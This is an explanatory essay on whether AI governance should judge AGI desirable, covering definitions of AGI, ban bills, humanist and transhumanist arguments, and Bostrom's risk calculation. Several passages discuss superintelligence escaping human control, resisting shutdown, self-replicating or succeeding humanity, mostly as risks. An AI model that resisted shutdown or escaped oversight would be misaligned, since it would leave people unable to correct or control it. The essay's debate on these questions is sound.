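# Should AI Governance Take a Position on Whether AGI Is Desirable?

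## What it means for governance to take a position on AGI

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) regulate how companies build it, and others would decide whether a certain kind of AI may exist at all. California's SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the developers of the largest AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought to the US Congress in September 2026 would permanently prohibit "superintelligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A developer can comply with SB 53 and keep building more capable systems as long as it files its reports and publishes its safety plans, but the Sanders bill would require it to stop short of superintelligence.

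The bill is based on a position on desirability, meaning a view about whether a technology is worth having, as distinct from whether it is possible, likely or safe. Scholars, campaigners and legislators disagree over whether AI governance should take such a position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and if so which one. AI governance is broader than AI law. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines it to include norms, policies and institutions as well as statutes, so a research ministry's budget, a treaty and a company's charter all count.

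### AGI and superintelligence

AGI is AI that matches human performance across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance across nearly all domains. According to Fortune (2025), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that could stand in for a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The phrase caught on through a separate suggestion in 2002, when the computer scientist Ben Goertzel asked colleagues for a title for a book he was co-editing on powerful AI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed the same three words.

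People still disagree about what "AGI" means, partly because of the word "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a thick concept, which is a philosopher's term for a concept that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. When we call a person or a machine intelligent, we say what it can do and also judge those abilities to be good, so anyone who defines AGI has to choose which abilities deserve that judgment.

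OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this wording assumes other kinds of work matter less. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework leaves out physical tasks, whereas Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine has to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Many accounts also treat intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever those goals are, so a machine's ability to recognize that an order is pointless or wicked doesn't count as intelligence.

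Putting numbers on the concept does not remove the choice. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, give each a weight of 10%, and call a total of 100% AGI. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories. The researchers concede that other weights could be reasonable. Suppose, then, that general knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%. GPT-5's scores on the three favoured abilities are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and its scores on the other seven add up to 2.8, so the total becomes

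0.20 × 2.9 + (0.40 ÷ 7) × 2.8 = 0.58 + 0.16 = 0.74.

The model has gained 17 points without changing at all.

Definitions of AGI can disagree about whether current systems qualify. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that they do, because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence about jobs. One person did all the scoring, using material from 2024 and 2025, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

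Using the word AGI does not imply support for building it. A legislator could adopt OpenAI's economic definition in order to outlaw what it describes. But the thick-concept argument gives reason to doubt that engineers could determine by testing alone whether AGI has arrived, which matters once a legal duty depends on the answer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes technological, sociotechnical and regulatory purposes for seeking a definition, and wording that suits a laboratory may not suit a court. One summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is close to AGI, while the press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* uses only "exceeds". SB 53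 avoids the problem by applying to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that requires no comparison with human minds.

### Four separate questions

Arguments about AGI tend to slide between four questions:

1. Is AGI possible?
2. When might it come?
3. Can anyone make it safe?
4. Would it be wanted even if it were safe?

Whether AGI is possible and when it might arrive are factual questions, although the date depends on how AGI is defined. Aguilera Briones cites surveys of experts, conducted before the current models existed. The experts' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but they put the date for a 50% chance of fully automated labour at 2116 or later.

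Some people think AGI has already arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he personally believes that his company has reached it. As of December 2026, the leading models work as agents, meaning they operate ordinary software by themselves over many steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also rates it as potentially able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step guidance.

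Many people disagree with Brockman. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian outlet Information Age that he was very confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's own chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". But if a government waits for them to agree before asking whether AGI is wanted, the product may already be on sale.

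Safety and desirability are harder to keep apart, because the same policy can rest on either. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the Sanders bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. This is an objection to a gamble. It would lose its force if someone showed that the odds were good. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, also objects to AI "designed to replace people". A proof of safety would not answer that complaint, since a perfectly safe machine could still replace people. (Aguirre himself lists what the public wants separately from what scientists think is safe.)

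The confusion also runs in the other direction. People who want AGI very much may think present methods of building it are reckless, and people who think it could be made safe may see little point in having it. *To AGI or not AGI?*, published by the pro-technology political group Transpolitica, gives three reasons for wanting AGI: curiosity about whether it can exist, what it might reveal about human minds, and help with problems beyond human ability. For the third, it cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whose list of such problems includes cancer, climate change and energy. It concedes that giving up AGI would be easier to accept if narrower kinds of AI and other technologies could solve the same problems. The value of AGI therefore depends partly on the alternatives, which safety tests don't assess.

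A more basic doubt is whether general intelligence is as valuable as its advocates assume. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the value of general intelligence is unproven on evolutionary timescales, and distinguishes three senses of "valuable": helping a species survive, being useful for other ends, and having worth in itself. Most public arguments for AGI are about its usefulness for other ends. The claim that an artificial mind would have worth in itself is much stronger, and raises the question of moral status, which is whether that mind's interests count for their own sake.

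### Three ways of taking a position

A government or company can take a position on AGI by stating an aim in a preamble, national strategy or charter. In its charter, for example, OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which presupposes that AGI is coming and that it can be a good thing. Even if it binds nobody, a stated aim shows officials and investors whether an institution leans toward or against AGI.

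A state that wants AGI can also use public money to fund research, subsidise chips or build computing centres, without announcing any aim. A grant programme for faster chips may bring AGI nearer even if the officials who run it don't intend that.

The most forceful way for governance to take a position on AGI is to permit or forbid it. Yet even a ban does not necessarily mean that its supporters think AGI is undesirable. A conditional prohibition lifts once stated conditions are met, such as proof of safety and public consent. Someone who strongly wants AGI could vote for one, just as someone eager for a new drug can support clinical trials. Support for a permanent ban is harder to reconcile with wanting AGI.

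Any of the three can occur without the others. SB 53 opens with legislative findings that praise AI's promise for medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science, and it sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. But it forbids no level of capability. The findings and the computing plan concern AI in general, and the statute takes no position on AGI.

A law can mention AGI without taking a position on whether it is desirable. A July 2025 bill, *Senate Bill 2604* (Bill Sponsor, 2025), would require the US Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. A military can prepare for something it wants, dreads, or has no opinion about. Where no law mentions AGI, building it is generally legal, and people disagree over whether leaving it legal amounts to a position.

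### Humanism and transhumanism since 1957

People's judgements about AGI draw on older arguments about what human beings are and should become. Humanism, broadly, is a long tradition that puts human reason and welfare at the centre of ethics. In the AGI debate, the word refers more narrowly to the view that AI should remain a tool under human authority and that human beings should not be replaced or surpassed.

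Transhumanism is the view that technology should be used to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, where he wrote that the human species "can, if it wishes, transcend itself". He expected people to do this together, as a species, and to remain human. Machines became part of this thinking in 1965, when the British cryptologist I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and would be the last invention humanity needed to make.

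An organised transhumanist movement formed in the 1980s and 1990s. The philosopher Max More gave transhumanism its modern definition in 1990. He presented it as a relative of humanism, with the same respect for reason and science and commitment to progress, except that transhumanists expect technology to alter human nature radically. Many transhumanists still describe themselves as humanism's heirs. They can readily accept humanism in the broad sense, but they reject the narrow sense, which limits what may surpass us.

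In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which later became Humanity+. Its declaration expresses concern for the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial minds. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which Hendrycks and colleagues cite for their definition of superintelligence, so the vocabulary of today's AI bills comes partly from a founder of organised transhumanism.

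Someone can want people to have longer lives and sharper minds, as transhumanists do, without accepting successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take over from humanity. Critics often treat the two views as closely related, and some group transhumanism with several related movements under the hostile label TESCREAL. When Transpolitica planned a new project for the 2020s, it made the word "transhumanist" less prominent because the word provoked hostile reactions.

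Critical posthumanism is an academic current, strongest in the humanities, that questions why humans should be at the centre of ethics and law. Despite its name, it is not a successor to transhumanism. It does not propose to enhance humans, and many of its writers are suspicious of transhumanists for keeping the old humanist picture of a rational self and only wanting to make that self more powerful.

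### The four positions

Four answers to the question of AGI and governance follow from these disagreements.

- **Humanist:** governance should keep AI a tool under human authority and refuse to let it replace or surpass human beings.
- **Transhumanist:** governance should treat advanced AI as a means of overcoming human limits, and should help to bring it about on good terms.
- **Neutral:** governance should prevent harm and leave the worth of AGI to citizens, in keeping with state neutrality, the principle that the state should not favour one conception of the good life over another (its opponents, called perfectionists, hold that the state may promote some conceptions).
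- **Without AGI:** governance should stop using AGI as a reference point and work towards specific goals instead, much as *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) proposes for science.

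## The case for a humanist vision

Humanists would keep AI a tool under human authority even if engineers learned how to make it safe. Many of them also fear accidents and extinction, but their distinctive arguments concern a future in which AI benefits people, the economy grows and nobody gets hurt. They object to that future because people in it would not be free, because pursuing it means treating the limits of human life as defects, or because it would leave people with little worth doing. A person can accept one of these reasons and reject the others, and each is a reason to oppose a different kind of machine.

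### Freedom under a kind master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a magazine that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Researchers who take this possibility seriously have mostly hoped to build "friendly" AI, which would keep looking after human interests even when it was far more powerful than any human. The philosopher Robert Sparrow replies that people would still be pets under such an AI, however kindly it treated them.

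Sparrow takes his account of freedom from Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary philosopher of republicanism (the old political tradition, not the American party). On the more familiar view, called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. Republicans think people are free only if nobody *could* stop them at will. In Pettit's definition, one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A democratic state constantly interferes with its citizens, but its power need not dominate them, because they can contest what it does and ultimately remove the government. A slave with a gentle master has no such check, so he is unfree even when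 the master leaves him alone.

A superintelligence that could defeat every attempt to restrain it would dominate people by Pettit's definition, even if it never harmed anyone. Its defenders might answer that it would interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow replies that such a system would be a benevolent dictator, and that power exercised in our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it.

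A better answer is that the AI could act as a civil service, carrying out what people decide after deliberating. Sparrow accepts this for AI that people actually use as a tool. But writers who want friendly AI generally assume that a superintelligence could outwit any human control, which is why they need it to be friendly. Such an AI would follow instructions because it wished to, and people would lose their freedom if it changed its mind.

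Sparrow admits that republican ideas about liberty are pushed to their limits if the machine's makers could guarantee that it would never turn against people. He still thinks people would be free only if it *could not* do so, and he doubts that anyone could build such a constraint into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives for good would also be dangerous, since a small mistake about people's interests would then be permanent.

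He adds Pettit's test of freedom, which is whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who knew they lived only by a machine's permission would learn to please it, much as dogs learn to please their owners.

This is a strong argument against AI that nobody could overrule. It doesn't apply to an AGI that matches a competent adult and runs on computers that people can switch off, though the owners of such a machine might dominate everyone else. It also depends on freedom being worth a great deal. Someone dying of a disease that only a superintelligence could cure may reasonably prefer the cure to freedom, and Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances do well to become AI's pets. Much of the writing on friendly AI presents that prospect as a promise, but he wants people to regard it as a threat.

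### Dignity and limits

Pope Leo XIV objects to more than rule by machines. He signed his encyclical on AI, a formal letter of papal teaching, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the conditions of industrial workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The letter is more about human beings than software. *What Do You Say AI Am?*, by Vanoni and Vimercati, two law professors at the University of Milan, calls it an anthropological manifesto, a statement of what a human being is.

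Leo does not think technology is morally neutral. He writes that it "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it", and he calls the concentration of AI in a few hands a structural injustice. He also thinks technology can heal, connect, educate and protect. But he believes AI systems have no experiences and do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, so he considers it a basic mistake to describe people as less efficient AI systems.

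Leo's argument about limits is a reply to transhumanism. As Vanoni and Vimercati reconstruct it, anyone who thinks that flourishing means greater capacity and efficiency must see every limit as a defect to correct. Leo holds that people flourish "not despite limitations, but often through them". Through vulnerability, suffering and failure, people may find wisdom and feel the closeness of others, and believers may feel the presence of God. Abolishing limits would therefore abolish part of what makes a life go well. Leo concludes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed".

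Leo's sentence makes more sense as a claim about human standing, that nothing a machine achieves could make human beings obsolete. "Surpassed" can't mean surpassed at particular tasks, because computers have beaten the best human players at chess and Go for years. On this reading, he leaves room for very capable AI but rules out building AI, or redesigning people, on the theory that humanity is a stage to get past.

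The word "often" also matters, because Leo does not claim that every limit is good for us. Spectacles and vaccines remove limits too. His argument gives a reason to distrust the ideal of a life without limits, but no test for telling limits that people should accept from those they should cure. A legislator deciding about a particular therapy or AI system would have to find that test elsewhere.

### Work and human purpose

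The classicist Josiah Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas reach similar conclusions from Aristotle. Their *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024) describes human beings as rational, social and communicative animals who live well by exercising those capacities together for good ends. Tasioulas's earlier *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) criticises computer scientists and economists for reducing ethics to the satisfaction of preferences. On that view, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine does the work, provided everyone gets what they want. Aristotelians think it makes a great difference, because much of the good in an activity lies in doing it.

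On this view, work provides achievement, which Ober and Tasioulas define as the valuable exercise of our powers in meeting difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. It also provides a kind of friendship among people working on a common project. The self-esteem that comes from achievement has political value too, because citizens who know they contribute can treat one another as equals.

The obvious reply is to pay people a universal basic income and let the machines get on with it. Ober and Tasioulas doubt that automation will raise productivity enough to fund one. Their more important point is that money would replace the wages and nothing else. They consider two further suggestions for how people might fill their days:

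- *Leisure.* John Maynard Keynes looked forward in 1930 to a future in which people would learn to enjoy life and stop striving. Ober and Tasioulas answer that passive enjoyment can't take the place of developing one's character and abilities.
- *Games.* The philosopher John Danaher has suggested that people could find achievement in playing games, and others would add virtual worlds. Ober and Tasioulas reply that most people play for fun, and that the aim of a game, such as getting a ball into a hole, is usually trivial. A nurse or a plumber achieves something that somebody needs.

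Unpaid work is a harder case for them. A woman who looks after her father or runs a village choir takes on a real challenge for a worthwhile purpose, without pay. A society without jobs might have far more of this. But the same worry applies if machines become better than people at caring and teaching, because her father would no longer need her help in the same way.

The argument from work applies to ordinary automation as well as AGI, since both can take away worthwhile jobs. Ober and Tasioulas are happy for automation to replace dull or dangerous jobs, but they want workers to have a say in which jobs those are. Germany gives workers such a say through representation on company supervisory boards.

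Ober and Tasioulas have a separate argument against AGI itself, which starts from Aristotle's mistaken defence of slavery. Aristotle held that some people were slaves by nature because they had enough reason to follow a master's plan but not enough to choose good ends for themselves, so a master could justly use them as living tools. He also admitted that nobody could reliably tell such people from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas think he invented the category because his ideal city needed the labour, and they suggest that AI companies risk repeating his error. Using a machine with human reason as a tool would be a kind of slavery, so any machine that people may rightly use as a tool must lack human reason. They conclude that "we should not try to create AGI".

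That conclusion holds even if AGI is perfectly safe, which makes it one of the few arguments aimed squarely at desirability. But it depends on which AGI one means. Ober and Tasioulas have in mind a machine that can step back from its goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing. A machine might meet OpenAI's economic definition without any such ability. There is also some tension in their view. They hold that morality is rooted in human nature, and that an AGI would probably have a different nature with a good of its own that we could hardly fathom. It is then not obvious how they can know that servitude would wrong it. (Caution may be enough for their purposes: nobody should create a being without knowing what they would owe it.)

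The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States, regards work as an essential part of human dignity and does not accept that AI adoption is inevitable. Its Tech Institute wants stronger collective bargaining rights and a voice for workers in AI research and development.

Digital humanism, a movement that began in Vienna, shares this refusal. TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) demands that humans continue to make decisions that could affect human rights, and that regulators intervene against technology monopolies. CAIML's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*, a plain-language version, says that technology must serve people, "not the other way around". *Key statements and conclusions from DigHum2025* (2025) reports that the movement's supporters, at a conference that year, firmly rejected technological determinism, the belief that technology follows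 its own course and society can only adapt. The movement gained an institution in 2026 with the founding of the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna, according to TU Wien Informatics' *Digital Humanism*.

Ober and Tasioulas argue that describing AGI as an unstoppable wave hides the fact that particular people are making choices about it, usually in their own interest. This matters for government because, if AGI were coming whatever anyone did, there would be no point in asking whether people wanted it.

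### What the Pro-Human AI Declaration asks for

Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has the fullest list of humanist demands. Its preamble, signed by the Institute, contrasts two paths. On one, companies race to replace people as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. On the other, AI tools that people can trust and control amplify human abilities. The preamble also mentions an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity itself. Washington Examiner's *AI must serve human flourishing* (2026), a conservative essay, gives Google co-founder Larry Page as an example, describing him as content for AI to replace the human race.

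The Declaration's clauses on control require that humans choose whether to delegate a decision to AI and be able to understand, guide and override the system that makes it. They also require powerful systems to have an off-switch, and they prohibit developers from designing AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

The clause on superintelligence would prohibit its development until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, together with strong public buy-in. FUTURAnetwork's *Fraternity in the age of AI*, a separate appeal, sets almost the same conditions, whereas Leo's "never" is unconditional. Even after the ban lifted, the clauses on human control would remain, and together they would exclude the future Sparrow describes, in which people are well treated but powerless.

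Another clause addresses lock-in, meaning changes that later generations can't undo. It requires that AI development not severely limit humanity's future options or irreversibly limit people's control over their future. This gives humanists a reason to prefer delay under uncertainty, because a legislature can repeal a mistaken ban but may be unable to undo the effects of permitting a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

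Under the clause on personhood, the law must not recognise AI systems as legal persons, and companies must not design systems that *deserve* to be persons. The second requirement implies that a machine could deserve personhood. It also puts Ober and Tasioulas's argument about slavery into practice, because people can avoid owning an artificial person by not building one. The clause doesn't settle the separate dispute over whether some existing systems already have interests that count.

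The first signatories listed are an odd group: Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern AI; Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump; Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama; and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed, and the Institute published the text alongside a poll showing wide support for its aims. The coalition is broad, but signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a signature does not commit anyone to a particular clause. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also supported the spirit and added its own statement that work must be central to any debate about AI policy.

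The Declaration never mentions AGI by name, only related ideas such as superintelligence and "highly autonomous" systems. That may have helped the coalition form, because humanists disagree about AGI. Ober and Tasioulas would not build it. *The Power of 10* (2026), in which a European group proposes ten rules for the digital world, treats announcements about AGI largely as company rhetoric. One of the Declaration's best-known signatories runs a team that aims to build superintelligence.

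### Humanist superintelligence, or none

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejects the race to AGI and says that his team at Microsoft will instead build "humanist superintelligence". This would consist of systems aimed at particular problems, mostly within a single domain, with real limits on their autonomy. His examples are medicine, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone who wants one. According to a later restatement in Business & Finance, humanist superintelligence must remain subordinate to humanity forever.

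Part of the disagreement with those who want no superintelligence is about what the word means. A machine that diagnoses better than every doctor but does nothing else is not a superintelligence in the usual sense, which implies general ability. Microsoft already has an early version of such a machine, MAI-DxO. Suleyman reports that it scored 85% on very hard diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on which doctors score about 20% at best. Sparrow could welcome such a system without inconsistency, since it has no power over anyone.

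But it may not be possible to keep an AI system within one domain. The companion that Suleyman describes would help people to learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which covers most of life. Even the medical system, MAI-DxO, works by coordinating general-purpose language models, so anyone who wants better diagnoses from it has a reason to want better general models too.

Suleyman also asks how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers, and reports that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer. Containment would have to work permanently, in every laboratory and country. He proposes building narrower and less autonomous systems instead, and his claim that these would pose less severe problems is plausible. But in the same essay he promises a superintelligence that "can't open a Pandora's Box", which would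 require the guarantee of containment that he says nobody has.

Competition makes this harder. Suleyman acknowledges that developers of less safe superintelligence may be able to move faster and operate more freely. A company that keeps to humanist limits would then fall behind, and its investors would notice. He calls for coordination among companies and governments, but this means that humanist superintelligence is no longer a choice one company can make alone. It depends on rules that stop everyone else from building the unlimited kind, much like the prohibition he signed. Humanist superintelligence might be stable under such a law, but there is little reason to expect it to last without one.

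Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, met similar doubts in November 2026. According to the news site Common Dreams, Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving, that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He wanted the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence was inevitable and to build technology that gave all humans greater agency. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, broadly agreed but noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wanted to stop the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiate an agreement with China. Senator Sanders responded by again calling for a pause and a ban.

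Wang and Fithian both reject a handover, so they disagree more about whom to rely on than about what they want. The republican idea of freedom supports Fithian's position. If people stay in charge only because a company has decided to keep them there, they depend on the company's goodwill, much as Sparrow fears they would depend on a machine's.

### Objections to putting humans first

Critical posthumanists think that the humanist programme starts from a mistaken premise. In *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Andrej Krištofík (2026) examines the European Union's AI Act and the expert guidelines behind it. The guidelines give human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status", and Krištofík argues that they define the human in opposition to the machine. He calls this opposition anachronistic,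 a word he takes from Luciano Floridi, who sat on the EU's own expert group. In his view, people now think, decide and communicate through technical systems, so the law is separating humans from machines when the two work as a whole.

Krištofík thinks the line also causes problems. The "human" at the centre of Western law is, in his view, a rational, property-owning individual, and rules built around that figure leave out everyone who doesn't fit it. He borrows an example from debates on autonomous weapons, in which lawyers discuss whether the operator has meaningful control and forget about the people living under the drones. He adds that human oversight can be ineffective when the overseer can't understand the system. He also cites research on courts which found that accountability improved when judges made AI fully part of their procedures instead of treating it as an outside tool. *Cyber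 Humanism in Education* (2025) makes a milder version of this complaint about digital humanism. It credits digital humanism with bringing justice and democracy into the debate but faults it for keeping people and technologies conceptually separate.

Humanists can accept much of this. The people under the drones are human beings, and a law that leaves them out should be changed to include them. If people oversee AI systems in name only, that is a reason to delegate less, or to build systems that people can understand. The distinction between humans and non-humans is still useful in an entangled world, because somebody has to answer for the harm an AI system causes. The Declaration accordingly forbids companies to use AI to avoid liability. A court can fine a company or imprison an executive, but it can't do either to a network of human and non-human actors. Krištofík sets aside AI consciousness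 and legal personhood, and says that human values need not be abandoned. His argument therefore challenges how European lawyers describe human beings, and someone could accept all of it and still vote to ban superintelligence.

A blunter objection is that putting humans first is a prejudice in favor of our own species, comparable to racism. If moral worth depends on intelligence or the capacity to suffer, a machine with that trait would matter as much as we do, and perhaps more.

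The philosopher Edward Harcourt (2026), in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, answers that intelligence is not why people matter to one another. He draws on Cora Diamond's paper "Eating Meat and Eating People". If killing were the only thing wrong with eating people, it would be fine to eat those who had already died, and nobody believes that. We also give people names rather than numbers, treat corpses with solemnity, and see a person's dementia as a tragedy, where we would see a fault in a machine. These responses come before any theory of what makes humans valuable, so a being that did better than us on every test would not outrank us for that reason.

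Harcourt shows that greater intelligence alone would not entitle AI to take our place, but not that other beings count for less. People are special to one another in roughly the way family members are, and a good parent still may not mistreat the neighbours' children. Humanists would need a further argument to give human interests automatic priority over those of a conscious machine, though several of them don't want to do so. Sparrow's complaint about domination would apply equally to any free beings whom a superintelligence ruled, and Ober and Tasioulas oppose AGI partly for the AGI's own sake.

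Leo believes that God created human beings in his own image, and that they become "more than human" through grace, not technology. Citizens who do not share this faith may ask why it should influence their laws. Harcourt replies that the special dignity of human beings needs no theology, since atheists also name their children and bury their dead. But this reply defends only dignity, not Leo's separate claim about limits, because a person can treat every human being as irreplaceable and still want to live for 300 years.

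Ober and Tasioulas offer a secular argument about limits. They say that being a biological human is part of what makes each of us the individual we are, so someone who uploaded their mind to a computer would cease to exist, whatever the computer went on to do. Uploading would also be a gamble, because nobody can know beforehand what would be good in an uploaded life. This argument is a serious objection to uploading but a weak one to a drug that slows ageing, because the patient would still be a biological human.

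Some Catholic writers make the same charge against transhumanism. The Catholic Herald (2026) reported that Cardinal Fernández, at the launch of the encyclical, detected something quasi-religious in transhumanism and posthumanism. Vanoni and Vimercati point out that Julian Huxley called his own creed a "religion without revelation". They argue that transhumanists have taken over old promises of a transfigured body and an immortal mind and now expect engineers to fulfil them. There is some truth in that. But if hopes of escaping death are a kind of faith, it follows at most that the state should be as wary of writing those hopes into law as it should be of writing the Pope's into law.

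## The case for a transhumanist vision

Transhumanists regard ageing, disease and the limits of human intelligence as harms, and they don't think a harm becomes acceptable because it is natural. Many also believe that AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, could end these harms far sooner than human researchers working alone. If so, delaying AGI would mean that some people die who could have been saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) says that 170,000 people die each day "of disease, aging, and other tragedies", or about 62 million a year.

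The transhumanist case for AGI assumes that dying of old age at 85 is a loss worth preventing, and that AGI is the quickest way to prevent it. Pope Leo and others who find value in human limits would at least qualify the first premise, which is moral. Some transhumanists hold that premise firmly but doubt the second, which is factual.

### Enhancement, abundance and succession

In Bostrom's paper, the main attraction of superintelligence is medical. He imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and restoring the old and sick to "full youthful vigor". He also mentions the possibility of uploading minds to computers, but his argument doesn't depend on it, so Ober and Tasioulas's objection to uploading doesn't undermine his case.

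Ben Goertzel, who helped give AGI its name, has another reason for wanting it built quickly. In Liron Shapira's interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he recalls that he was at first simply curious about the universe and gradually came to believe that AGI could "cure aging and death and scarcity". He also came to suspect that beneficial superintelligence may be the only thing that can stop humanity from destroying itself. On this view, going without AGI is an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. Goertzel wants many groups to develop AGI in the open, so that a few corporations, governments or armies don't control it.

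Goertzel's optimism depends on what a superintelligence would want. Many safety researchers accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine could be indifferent to people. Goertzel calls the thesis dishonest and misleading. He thinks a superintelligence might well become compassionate even if it started out "kind of nasty". But he admits he has tried to convince himself of this and hasn't quite managed to, which is a reason to be cautious about following his advice to go faster.

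Other advocates care less about changing people than about growth. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as summarised in *Full speed ahead!* by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes that a "country of geniuses in a data center" will compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Amodei has since written a companion essay on the dangers. Suleyman hopes to get similar benefits from narrower systems, so abundance is a reason for AGI only if those systems would deliver much less of it. Ober and Tasioulas would also ask what people are supposed to do all day in such a world. Bostrom answers at length in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), arguing that life could stay meaningful after work and scarcity had ended, though Häggström expects most readers to say "yuck".

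Successionists would accept AI as humanity's heir. The roboticist Hans Moravec published an early version of the idea in *Mind Children* (1988), in which intelligent machines are humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the method of training machines through reward), has argued in interviews that succession to AI, or to people augmented by it, is inevitable:

1. No single authority speaks for humanity or could enforce a common plan.
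2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

He suggests that people could regard such machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession is likely, not that it would be good. To call it good, a successionist must also claim that intelligence or experience matters equally whoever has it. The claim about experience is more plausible, but the machines that replaced people might have no experiences, and no one yet knows how to rule that out. In that case, nobody would be left for whom anything could go well. Transhumanists who hope to live for centuries can object more simply that they would be among the people replaced.

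### How much risk would longer lives justify?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation. A patient with advanced coronary disease may die in surgery, but without it he will probably die within months. Bostrom thinks writers who compare AGI to Russian roulette forget that everyone alive already has a fatal condition.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without it, L1 the number they would have with it, and p the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

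(1 − p) × L1 > L0, or equivalently p < 1 − L0/L1.

For L0 he subtracts the median age, a little over 30, from world life expectancy, about 73, and rounds the result to 40. For L1 he supposes that rejuvenation would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that constant risk, a person can expect to live about 1 ÷ 0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

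That number has attracted most of the attention, but it depends heavily on how long people would live afterwards. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a second case, in which they would have 60 years left, and the same formula gives the thresholds for 80 and 50 years.

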